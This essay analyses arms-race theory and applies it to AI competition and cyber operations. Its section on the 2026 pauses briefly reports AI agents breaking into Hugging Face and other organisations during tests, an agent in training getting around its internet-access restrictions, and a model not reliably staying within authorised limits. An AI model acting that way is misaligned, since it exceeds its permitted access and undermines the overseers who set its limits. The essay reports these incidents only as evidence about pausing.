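He also blamed pressure at home. He spoke of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weapons, by which he meant that once a weapon worked well, people in many places pressed the government to buy far more than it needed. He had felt some of this pressure himself. In December 1962 he privately advised President Kennedy to buy double the required strategic forces.

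George Rathjens, an MIT scientist who had served on defence advisory panels, thought uncertainty led each side to react to the other's actions. In his 1969 *Scientific American* article *The Dynamics of the Arms Race*, he wrote that the race would not slow until each side knew more about the other's forces and intentions. Suppose each government can estimate its rival's force only to within 20 per cent, and builds to match the highest plausible figure. If one has 100 missiles, the other builds up to 120, the first builds up to 144, and after ten steps the figure is 619. With perfect information, both would stop at 100.

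### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, had already written down a general version of this process. Let $x$ and $y$ be two countries' levels of arms. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h.$$

The reaction rates $k$ and $l$ measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. The fatigue terms $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly the cost of each country's own arms holds it back. Richardson thought of $g$ and $h$ as grievances, but they can stand for any pressure to build, including domestic pressure, that doesn't depend on the rival's arms.

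Suppose the two countries are identical, with fatigue of 1 and a domestic drive of 10. Arms stop growing when $kx - x + 10 = 0$, so each country settles at $10/(1-k)$. The table also shows what happens if country A's domestic drive falls to zero while B's stays at 10.

| Reaction rate | Level at which each settles | A's level without its domestic drive | B's level in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
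| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 47 | 53 |
| 1 or more | never settles | never settles | never settles |

At a reaction rate of exactly 1, both countries add 10 units a year forever, and above 1 the growth accelerates. At 0.9 the build-up eventually stops, but at ten times the level that domestic drive alone would have produced.

The last column shows why the argument over action-reaction matters for restraint. If the reaction rate is 0.9, pressure for arms in one country accounts for nearly half of the other's arsenal, so reducing that pressure can make the rival's arsenal much smaller. If the rate is zero, the rival won't respond at all. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said of the Soviet Union that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build".

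It can be hard to tell early on which kind of race is under way. If each country starts from nothing, it would have 18 units after two years at a reaction rate of 0.9, 20 at a rate of 1, and 22 at a rate of 1.1, but only the race at 0.9 ever ends.

*Arms Race*, an encyclopedia article, points out that the countries in Richardson's model react to each other like automatons. They don't consider whether more arms would make them safer. If Glaser is right that a government with a secure retaliatory force should respond to interceptors but not to extra warheads, Richardson's equations need a different reaction rate for each kind of weapon.

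### Wohlstetter's forecasts

Many critics of American policy said that the Pentagon always exaggerated the Soviet threat, built weapons to meet the exaggerated threat, and so forced the Soviet Union to respond. Albert Wohlstetter (1974), who had stressed the vulnerability of bombers in 1958, attacked this idea in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* He took 51 forecasts from the annual statements of defence secretaries between 1962 and 1971 and compared each with what the Soviet Union had deployed by the forecast date.

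| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Middle of the forecast range, as a share of the actual number | Forecasts whose high end exceeded the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 11 | 67% | 2 |
| Submarine missiles | 15 | 74% | 3 |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 91% | 2 |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 77% | 2 |

The middle of the forecast range was too high in only two of the 51 cases. The errors are larger if one leaves out missiles that the Americans could already see in place or under construction. By that count, the Soviet Union added three times as many new intercontinental missiles as the forecasts had implied. In April 1965 McNamara said that nothing indicated the Soviet Union was trying to build a force as large as the American one. The Soviet Union had about 200 intercontinental missiles at the time and 570 two years later.

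The choice of years helps Wohlstetter, because it leaves out the "missile gap". Around 1960 Americans expected the Soviet Union to build intercontinental missiles much faster than it did, and the United States planned its own large missile force while that fear was fresh. Wohlstetter replied that Americans had underestimated the Soviet Union's shorter-range missiles by about as much during the same period. But those missiles could hit Europe and not the United States, so the two errors would hardly have cancelled out for an American planner. A writer in The New York Review of Books insisted that government experts had usually overestimated the danger, but gave no count to compare with the 51 forecasts.

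The forecasts refute the claim that Americans always overestimated Soviet forces. They don't refute action-reaction, since a government that expects its rival to build little may build little in response. Wohlstetter's spending figures are harder to reconcile with McNamara's argument. In *Rivals, but No "Race"* (1974), he showed that the American budget for strategic forces, adjusted for inflation, fell from over $19 billion in its peak years to under $7 billion in 1974, a fall of about 8 per cent a year from 1961. For much of that time, the Soviet Union was adding missiles rapidly.

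Part of the fall came from scrapping expensive bombers and air defences as cheaper missiles replaced them. The number of American offensive warheads rose by about half between 1958–60 and 1972, while their average yield fell by more than three-quarters. The period therefore looks like a build-up when measured in warheads, but a decline when measured in dollars or megatons. After Wohlstetter's figures end, multiple-warhead missiles raised the count much further.

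He also saw that a larger threat may discourage a response. A 1958 planning study described a scenario in which the Soviet Union built 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and the West then built half a million to destroy the Soviet missiles. Wohlstetter noted that half a million missiles would have cost more than the American national product. Long before that point, a government would decide that the effort wasn't worth the money, as McNamara did when he refused a heavy missile defence.

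Later studies mostly found that the rivals reacted to each other, but weakly. According to War on the Rocks, a classified RAND study that Fritz Ermarth and Thomas Wolfe finished in 1973 described the interaction as episodic and sluggish. The Pentagon's history of the competition up to 1972 found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected every sweeping generalisation, including the idea of inexorable Soviet designs.

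Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, quote that history in making a much stronger case against McNamara's idea. They say they found no evidence that American restraint ever led to restraint elsewhere. They wrote for an institute that favours modernising American nuclear forces, and many of the former officials they interviewed had worked on those forces. But they also cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon that is harder to discount. It concluded that the Soviet Union responded to improvements in the quality of American weapons, but built so many weapons mainly because its defence industry needed steady production.

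Action-reaction may be weaker still among today's nuclear powers. The Atlantic Council's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (2022) concludes that since the Cold War, American, Russian and Chinese nuclear programmes have mostly not been responses to one another's nuclear build-ups, except perhaps in shorter-range weapons. This need not contradict the evidence that China built its silos partly out of fear for its retaliatory force, because interceptors and better sensors can threaten that force even if rivals add no nuclear weapons.

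### Services and contractors

Graham Allison and Frederic Morris, in *Armaments and Arms Control* (1975), looked inside the government for what rivals don't explain about the competition. They argued that weapons come out of organisations with their own missions, budgets and routines, and that a president often chooses among options that a service prepared years earlier. An air force run by pilots will ask for a new bomber whatever the Soviet Union is doing. The total of 1,000 Minuteman missiles was partly a compromise between the Air Force, which had wanted far more, and some of Kennedy's advisers, who thought fewer would do.

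The political scientist James Kurth (1984) tested strategic, bureaucratic, democratic and economic explanations against the main weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon administrations, and added two "imperatives" of his own. Under the follow-on imperative, a company whose production line is about to run out of work gets a contract for a similar weapon. Lockheed, for example, built the Polaris submarine missile, then its successor Poseidon, then Trident. Under the bail-out imperative, the government gives a large contract to a company in financial trouble.

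That sequence doesn't prove Kurth right, because a navy that wanted better missiles for purely strategic reasons would probably also have gone back to the company that knew how to make them. Kurth's account predicts that new contracts will come when old ones are ending, while McNamara's predicts that they will follow news about Soviet weapons. Both could be true if contractors use such news to win the orders they already want.

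Bureaucratic accounts do not imply constant growth either. Wohlstetter pointed out that many officials compete for the same money and that some have the job of cutting budgets. Organisations also tend to resist new things. An air force may keep buying crewed aircraft long after drones would serve it better, and in that case domestic pressure slows the race.

### Who is paying for AI?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget, according to the summary of an interview that Paul Scharre gave to 80,000 Hours in October 2025. Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. On a defence budget of roughly $850 billion, 1 per cent is $8.5 billion, so the four companies planned to invest about 85 times as much.

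The comparison is rough because the companies' total covers buildings and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI, while the Pentagon's leaves out much classified work and may not count software inside larger weapons programmes. The Pentagon's spending on drones and AI may also have grown since the interview. But even if the true military figure were five times higher, the companies would still be investing about 17 times as much.

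Military orders are therefore unlikely to be driving most of the investment, the way they drove missile production. That doesn't rule out strategic motives, because a government that wants to beat China can also help private companies build by easing rules, granting permits or restricting chip exports. The companies' behaviour over exports is better evidence of their own motives. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Charles Ferguson (2026) blames American and European technology firms for undermining export controls on China, which he regards as a disaster because he believes AI is becoming central to military power. But firms that lobby to sell advanced chips to a rival's industry are behaving like businesses looking for customers.

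The companies do compete, and some of what they want is relative. A developer whose model falls behind may lose customers and researchers to the leader. Richardson's equations could describe Google and Microsoft as well as two governments. But commercial AI is useful even without a lead. An airline can save money with the second-best model, and the model's supplier can earn money from it. Prestige may matter too. Hatz notes that one study in the review compares the American and Chinese rivalry in AI to the Space Race, in which both superpowers spent heavily for prestige.

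Scharre calls the military side of the rivalry a competition in adoption rather than an arms race. He thinks getting a technology first, or having the best version, usually matters less than working out how to use it, as armies had to do with tanks and aircraft. If he's right, a country could have the best models and still fall behind because its officers won't change how they fight.

Some of Ferguson's evidence supports Scharre, even though Ferguson thinks an arms race is already under way. The Pentagon published a plan in December 2025 to raise military drone production to 300,000 by 2027, while Ukraine expects to make ten million drones in 2026. By then, the war in Ukraine had for years been showing what drones could do. Ferguson blames the slow American response on rigid military institutions and contractors that depend on expensive crewed weapons, which is close to what Allison and Morris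 would have expected.

Ukraine and Russia react to each other much faster. Ukrainian companies work directly with units at the front, and Ferguson says they now measure product cycles in weeks. A country at war quickly finds out which of its weapons have stopped working, but in peacetime it has to guess. Like Kenneth Payne, Scharre expects governments to be unsure whose software is better, since they can't count it as they count aircraft. American planners badly underestimated Soviet missiles even though they could photograph the silos. Rathjens's problem of uncertainty could be much worse with AI.

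Scharre does fear an arms race in speed. If one side lets machines choose targets without waiting for people, its rival may feel it has to do the same, even if the machines make bad decisions. He compares this to high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares too fast for anyone to intervene. In this narrower competition, the reaction rate could be high even if both sides spend very little.

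### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times in 2026, which a company concerned only with staying ahead would not do while its competitors carried on. In July, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later paused the training meant to prepare its latest models for release for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run of that type until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

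A wider pause followed in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would halt all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

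OpenAI gave up a release when it could expect to fall behind its competitors. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

The contest formula gives a rough estimate of how much a pause might reduce a company's chance of winning. Suppose two companies are level, AI capability doubles every four months, and one of them makes no progress for two weeks. The other then has a lead of about 8 per cent. If small leads matter little ($m = 1$), the company that paused still has a 48 per cent chance of winning. If they matter a great deal ($m = 10$), its chance falls to 31 per cent. OpenAI's pause in August was only partial, so it would have reduced the company's chance by less than this. But a company convinced that a small lead decides everything would still have been reluctant to accept even a partial pause.

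Anthropic's behaviour is harder to interpret. In February 2026 Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is the clearest evidence that rivals affect a developer's pace, because Anthropic made its restraint depend on its lead over them. In August, however, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organisations during tests, so it had reasons to stop that were unrelated to OpenAI.

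These cases show that competition does not force every company to keep going at full speed, but they are much weaker evidence about longer pauses. The August pauses lasted only weeks, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it allowed its largest training run to resume. A company in a fierce race might still stop for two weeks if it feared that another break-in would bring lawsuits, new regulation or the loss of its customers. In Richardson's terms, the incidents may have raised the cost of continuing without changing how strongly the company reacts to its rivals.

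The pauses also can't show whether governments would hold back. The companies that stopped are American, and so are their closest competitors. A better test will come if a pause lasts several months and lets a Chinese developer catch up. The September pause could become such a test, since OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident of its additional safeguards. Public calls by AI executives to slow down are weaker evidence than the pauses, because executives give up very little by making them.

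### Telling the causes apart

Rivalry isn't necessarily the cause when American and Chinese investment rise together. If chips become twice as good for the same price, companies in both countries will buy more of them, and their spending will look like action and reaction even if they ignore each other. The two explanations differ more clearly in their predictions about particular events.

| Event | If commercial causes dominate | If strategic causes dominate |
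|---|---|---|
| A Chinese developer unexpectedly catches up | American firms respond mainly where they might lose customers | Washington adds money or orders even where no sales are at risk |
| Demand for AI products falls | Investment falls with it | The government pays to keep data centres and developers going |
| A large Chinese market opens to American chips | Firms sell, and the government lets them | The government blocks the sales despite the lost income |
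| A domestic competitor pauses | Others gain customers and may slow down too | Others keep their pace unless China also slows |

Researchers would need dated records to use these tests. From companies, they would need records of investment decisions alongside customer orders, borrowing costs, competitors' launches and the share of computing power that goes to military customers. From governments, they would need AI budgets broken down by purpose and the intelligence estimates that officials had when they set those budgets. If American military spending on AI rose after each higher estimate of Chinese ability, and fell or levelled off after lower ones, that would be good evidence that the United States was reacting to China.

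A fall in demand would be the most informative event, but it could still mislead. If Washington rescued a failing AI developer, officials would probably say the country needed the company to compete with China. Kurth would suspect they were protecting jobs and investors. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know whether the government also rescued companies with no military value, and whether it would have let the developer fail if China had been far behind.

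## Whether AI leads accumulate or wear off

If Chinese developers could match every new American AI system within a few months, an American lead would soon lose most of its value. The lead would be worth far more if having the better system made the next one easier to build. In *Causes of War*, the MIT political scientist Stephen Van Evera called a resource cumulative if having it helps a state protect or acquire other resources. He argued that states compete harder over such resources because a state that loses one contest enters the next one weaker.

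### When one conquest pays for the next

Van Evera's main example was industry. Nazi Germany extracted an average of 33 per cent of the prewar national product of its main conquests in western and central Europe, after subtracting the costs of occupation. It mobilised about 52 per cent of its own national product for the war. Its conquests therefore helped to pay for further ones. Three of the ten panzer divisions that led the invasion of France in 1940 used vehicles taken from Czechoslovakia.

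Land can be cumulative too if it helps a country defend the rest of its territory. Israel valued the land it occupied in 1967 because it gave the army room to stop an invasion. Van Evera thought this room became less essential once Israel had nuclear weapons. A country that can destroy any attacker gains little safety from another province or steel mill.

Conquerors usually get less from a resource than its previous owner did, because workers resist and police cost money. Van Evera called the difference the transfer discount. Peter Liberman, whose *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) supplied the German figures, argued that a ruthless occupier could still profit from a modern industrial society. Stephen Brooks disagreed in *Producing Security* (2005), because companies now spread production over many countries and a conqueror captures only part of a supply chain. Van Evera also doubted it, because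 an occupier who restricts computers and travel to prevent resistance ruins the firms that depend on them.

Liberman has good evidence about the heavy industry of the 1940s, but Brooks's objection fits AI hardware better. Taiwan's chip factories need Dutch machines, American software and engineers who might flee, so China could not simply seize them and keep production going. It would still gain relative to the United States by cutting off American developers' chip supply. A trained AI model loses much less of its value when taken. A thief who copies its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, gets nearly everything the owner has. But the owner still has the model too, so the theft ends the owner's lead without giving the thief one.

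Van Evera believed that governments had usually overestimated cumulativity. During the Cold War, many Americans feared that if one poor country fell to communism, its neighbours would follow, and he thought they exaggerated the danger. Governments could make the same mistake with AI, and one that wrongly expected that leads would accumulate would race as hard as one that was right.

### Months and multiples

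One can measure an AI lead in time or in level. If a follower reaches each level of capability $L$ months after the leader, and capability doubles every $T$ months, then the leader's system is

$$G = 2^{L/T}$$

times as capable as the follower's.

| Capability doubles every | Gap at a 2-month lag | Gap at a 4-month lag | Gap at an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
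| 4 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |

A four-month lag means a twofold gap in capability if capability doubles every four months, and a sixteenfold gap if it doubles every month. In the contest formula with $m = 1$, the leader's chance of winning is 67 per cent in the first case and 94 per cent in the second, although the lag is the same.

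A follower can cut the number of months it trails the leader and still fall further behind in capability. If its lag drops from eight months to four while the time capability takes to double drops from four months to one, the gap grows from fourfold to sixteenfold.

The multiple also depends on the measure used. Doubling the length of the tasks that a system can finish might add only a few points to its test score, so the same lead can look large or small. The lag in months is the same on either measure. If that lag stays constant, the multiple grows only when progress speeds up, so its growth depends largely on whether AI is accelerating its own development.

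### Does AI speed up AI research?

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude leads or collaborates in more than 90 per cent of the work, but does none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic based the estimate on internal records such as Slack messages.

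Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The evidence is weaker than that, because the figure measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the work goes. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 35 per cent faster. The actual speed-up could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller if people must spend time checking its work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at the company.

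Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. Their condition, in simpler notation, is

$$r \times u \times c > 1.$$

The return to research, $r$, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. (More efficient algorithms need less computing power to reach the same capability.) Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so $r$ is about 1. The term $c$ is the gain in capability from each 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency, about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The remaining term, $u$, is the proportional increase in research productivity from a model that scores one point higher. Acceleration can sustain itself only if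 $u$ exceeds $1/6.5$, or about 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise in a model's score has recently raised engineers' productivity by about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when the evidence did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

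They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also warns in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

The estimate of $r$ is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency but also list estimates of 3.5 and 10. Using either of those in the same formula changes the threshold.

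| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per index point | Is a fourfold speed-up enough? | Is a twofold speed-up enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% | no | no |
| 3.5 times | 13% | no | no |
| 10 times | 7% | yes | no |

An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If engineers' entire gain had come from the last eight points, the recent rate would be over 17 per cent a point, already above the main threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, so their finding that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining may not hold for long.

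The threshold also affects whether a lead grows or shrinks. Suppose two countries have equal numbers of researchers and chips and do not share discoveries. Below the threshold, the leader's next improvement is harder to find than the follower's, and the leader's better AI does not make up for that. The follower therefore improves by a larger percentage, and the gap narrows. Above the threshold, the leader improves faster and pulls away.

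Even then it might not pull away for long. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Epoch AI, the research institute behind the index, estimates that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If AI produces ideas faster than a company can test them, the supply of chips limits its progress. Some improvements also have a ceiling. Software that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

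AI companies can also use a lead to make money and then buy chips with it. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop, which can work even if AI does no research. It is closest to Van Evera's idea, because one resource buys another. But it is slower than the research loop. Investors also still provide most of the money, so a company that is behind can buy chips too if investors expect it to recover.

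*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that if organisations learn from one another, the whole field can accelerate even when no single organisation could do so alone. This acceleration need not widen the leader's lead. Suppose each developer's next improvement equals 0.6 of its own last one plus 0.5 of its rival's. The leader starts with an improvement of 10 and the follower with none. In the next round they improve by 6 and 5, then by 6.1 and 6.0, and after that both improvements grow by about 10 per cent a round. The leader stays about 11 units ahead, which matters less as the totals rise. If the two learned nothing from each other, the leader's improvements would shrink from 10 to 6 to 3.6.

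### How quickly rivals catch up

Followers have a cost advantage. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a developer that waits a year can match the leader's old system with a third of the computing power, provided it has learned the better methods. But *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* warned that if new systems needed so much computing power that only the richest countries could afford them, AI could add to those countries' advantage.

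The lag between the best AI models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, is a rough measure of how fast capability spreads. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that it averaged about three months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, put it at four to eight months that December. The lag is short, but the gap has not been shrinking on every measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3 per cent in March 2026, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024.

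The leading AI companies have often overtaken one another. The Arena leaderboard ranks models by asking people to choose between two answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first from May 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in March 2024. Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have all led since then. In March 2026 Anthropic scored 1,503, OpenAI 1,481 and the Chinese company DeepSeek 1,424, according to Stanford HAI. At those scores, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 per cent of the time, and to DeepSeek's about 61 per cent of the time.

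Larger leads have not lasted long either. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, put Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 nearly five points ahead of any other developer's best model on its index. On the version of the index introduced in September, Fable 5 scored 50 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra scored 53. OpenAI had passed the June leader in about three months, but only tied Anthropic, whose Fable 5.1 also scored 53.

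This evidence suggests that leads are more likely to wear off than accumulate, at least among American companies. These companies hire from the same pool of researchers and can buy similar chips, so they may catch up with one another more easily than China can catch up with them. Even so, Ferguson thinks China's AI industry is approaching parity with America's.

Public rankings can also hide a growing lead. Stanford HAI reports that models now get near-maximum scores within months on tests their designers expected to stay difficult for years. Two models that both score close to the maximum look equal even if one is much better at harder work. Rankings also leave out models that companies use only internally, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI shelved. A company whose models greatly speed up its own AI research would have good reason to keep its best model to itself.

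### Invention and diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that inventing a technology first matters as much as spreading it through the economy. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) compares past industrial revolutions, including the one before 1914, when Germany led the world in chemicals but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits the many ordinary American engineers who brought machine tools and interchangeable parts into one industry after another. He expects AI to be a similar general-purpose technology, with its largest effects coming decades after its invention.

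If he is right, a four-month lead in models matters little compared with how well countries use them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. If one country takes ten years to adopt a technology widely and another takes 15, the faster country still finishes years earlier even if it gets the technology four months later.

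Katzke and Futerman accept much of this for AI that improves gradually. They expect rivals to keep rough military parity in that case, and think a country might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from building it first. They make an exception for a superintelligence that improves fast enough to give a decisive strategic advantage. Ding's history offers little guidance there, because people had to install steam engines and machine tools. AI that could redesign factories and write the software to run them might spread much faster, though someone would still have to build the machines and persuade an army to use them.

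Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, because it has a broader supply of people with the right skills. Ferguson is much less confident about the military side. He expects Chinese manufacturers to make between 8 and 15 million drones in 2026, far more than the United States could produce. But he notes that China has not fought a war since 1979 and lacks data for training military AI, whereas Ukraine carried out more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025. Such data may accumulate, since better drones hit more targets and each strike yields more data. Ukraine can also give the data to allies that have done none of the fighting, which would pass on the advantage.

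### What would settle it

The most useful measure would be how many doublings the leader is ahead, $L/T$, where $L$ is the follower's lag and $T$ is the doubling time. An independent tester could give every developer's models the same private tasks and record when each developer first reached each level. Leads would be accumulating if $L/T$ rose as AI took over more of the research, even if the lag in months stayed the same, and wearing off if $L/T$ fell.

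That record would not show why the gap had changed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a company could randomly assign older and newer models to its teams and measure how much more researchers get done with the more capable one. They also propose a cheaper method, which is to survey research managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power for experiments, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, then AI that replaces researchers will not widen a lead much without more chips.

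*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking capital's share of research budgets, which should rise as companies replace staff with computing. To learn whether faster research helps one developer or the whole field, researchers would also need to know how long rivals take to reproduce an improvement.

Most of this information is inside the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. The tests would also have to cover unreleased models, and a leading company may be reluctant to agree because the results would show its rivals how far behind they were.

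## What cyber operations show about advantages that expire

A country loses a lead in AI when its rivals catch up, but it can lose a cyber capability just because a software company fixes a bug. Governments have competed under this condition for about three decades, so cyber operations are the closest existing example of a military capability that no country can build once and then keep.

A perishable capability loses its value with time, use or discovery. Many cyber capabilities depend on a vulnerability (a bug that weakens a program's security) and an exploit (code that uses the bug to get into a computer or take control of it). A zero-day is a vulnerability with no published fix, or patch. The Stuxnet worm, which the United States and Israel used against Iran's nuclear programme, relied on four zero-days in Microsoft software.

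An exploit stops working when the target installs a patch, or when programmers happen to remove the bug while rewriting the code. An attacker can also lose access if the target replaces a computer or changes its passwords. When an attacker uses an exploit, the victim may notice and work out how the attacker got in. But Hall and Rowe, in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, dispute the claim that a cyberweapon works only once, because the victim first has to detect the attack, find the bug, analyse the code, and then write and install a patch.

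Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that how long a cyberweapon stays effective depends on the attacker and the defender as well as on the technology. He thinks the short life of cyberweapons benefits great powers, presumably because they have the resources to keep replacing the ones that stop working.

### How long a secret flaw lasts

The best data come from a group of exploit developers who let RAND study their work from 2002 to 2016. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart 2017) examined 207 of the group's exploits and estimated lifetimes from 127 of them. It counted an exploit as expired once somebody else had found and disclosed a vulnerability it used. The average lifetime was 6.9 years. A quarter of the exploits expired within about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

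These lifespans are long for a weapon that is reputed to expire quickly. If the risk of discovery is constant, an average life of 6.9 years means losing about 13 per cent of the stock each year. Ablon and Bogart also calculate that the typical yearly loss to outside discovery is under 6 per cent, so the rate is uncertain by a factor of about two.

The study is less informative about what happens once a government starts using an exploit. The developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed said exploits mostly stopped working because the code changed, and none thought a customer's operations had exposed one. But they usually didn't know what their customers did with the exploits.

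The sample also comes from a single group. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the study measures how often vulnerabilities become public, while critics of government secrecy worry that rival agencies will find the same vulnerabilities in secret. Russia or China could already have had an exploit that Ablon and Bogart counted as alive.

### A stock that needs constant replacement

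Suppose an agency develops 12 new exploits a year and each works for two years on average. Its stock settles at 24, because at that level it loses 12 a year. In general, if $n$ is the number of new exploits a year and $L$ their mean life in years, the stock is

$$S = nL.$$

If better defences halve the mean life of an exploit to one year, the agency has to double its output to 24 a year to stay level. If it stops developing exploits while the mean life is still two years, only about 15 will work after one year and three after four years. A country that stops making nuclear warheads can keep most of them for decades if it maintains them. A government that wanted to be able to sabotage a rival's AI project at any time would have to keep renewing its access, just as the agency has to keep developing exploits.

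The table assumes a constant risk of discovery. The last column shows how many exploits an agency needs against one target to keep the chance of losing them all within a year below 1 per cent, if each is lost independently of the others.

| Mean life | New exploits a year to sustain 24 | Share lost in a year | Exploits needed against one target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 3.5 | 13% | 3 |
| 2 years | 12 | 39% | 5 |
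| 1 year | 24 | 63% | 11 |
| 6 months | 48 | 86% | 32 |

Expiry alone doesn't rule out a sufficiency point. Ablon and Bogart suggest that a few backup exploits may be enough, and report that private developers tend not to stockpile many for the same target. An agency that needs only a few backups has enough as long as it keeps producing exploits at a certain rate.

The rate at which a country must find new exploits depends more on its rival's defences than on its rival's attacks. American exploits still work if China doubles its own stock, but if China fixes its software twice as quickly, the United States must find exploits twice as fast to keep the same number working, much as Britain needed Chevaline once Moscow had interceptors. The assumption that exploits fail independently is also generous, because one new security measure can disable many at once. The exploits the group found in 2010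 fared worse than those from any other year, possibly because software makers introduced new protections in 2011.

A point of sufficiency is harder to reach when a country is protecting its own networks. A defence that stops today's intruders may fail against more skilled ones next year, so the defender has to keep improving as its rivals do.

Expiry also affects when governments attack. Suppose an exploit is worth 10 if an agency uses it today and 13 if it saves it for a crisis a year from now. Waiting makes sense only if the exploit has more than a 77 per cent chance of still working then. If exploits last 6.9 years on average, the chance is 87 per cent and the agency should wait, but if they last two years, it is 61 per cent and the agency should use the exploit now.

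In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, Smeets explains that buying exploits makes this pressure worse because the seller may have other customers, and a careless one could expose the exploit for everyone. Leaked documents showed that the CIA had bought four of the 14 exploits it was using against Apple's iOS. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs much of America's electronic spying, used a tool called FOXACID to save its most valuable exploits for the most important targets and use less valuable ones where the victim was likely to notice.

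### Persistent engagement

For about two decades, American military thinking about cyberspace borrowed from nuclear deterrence. Rivals would hold back because they knew the United States had fearsome capabilities and might use them. In 2018 US Cyber Command adopted an approach called persistent engagement. It would "defend forward" by entering networks outside the United States to disrupt attackers before they struck. Its commander, General Paul Nakasone, wrote that "we cannot operate episodically". He wanted a force that would do more than occasional reconnaissance.

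Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett developed the theory and set it out in full in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022). IDA (2024), the research institute where Fischerkeller works, describes the book as an alternative to deterrence theory, which cannot fully explain cyber conflict. *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, published in The National Interest, argues that nuclear security comes from not acting while threatening an assured response, and conventional security from acting occasionally, in crises and wars, whereas in cyberspace states have to act continuously.

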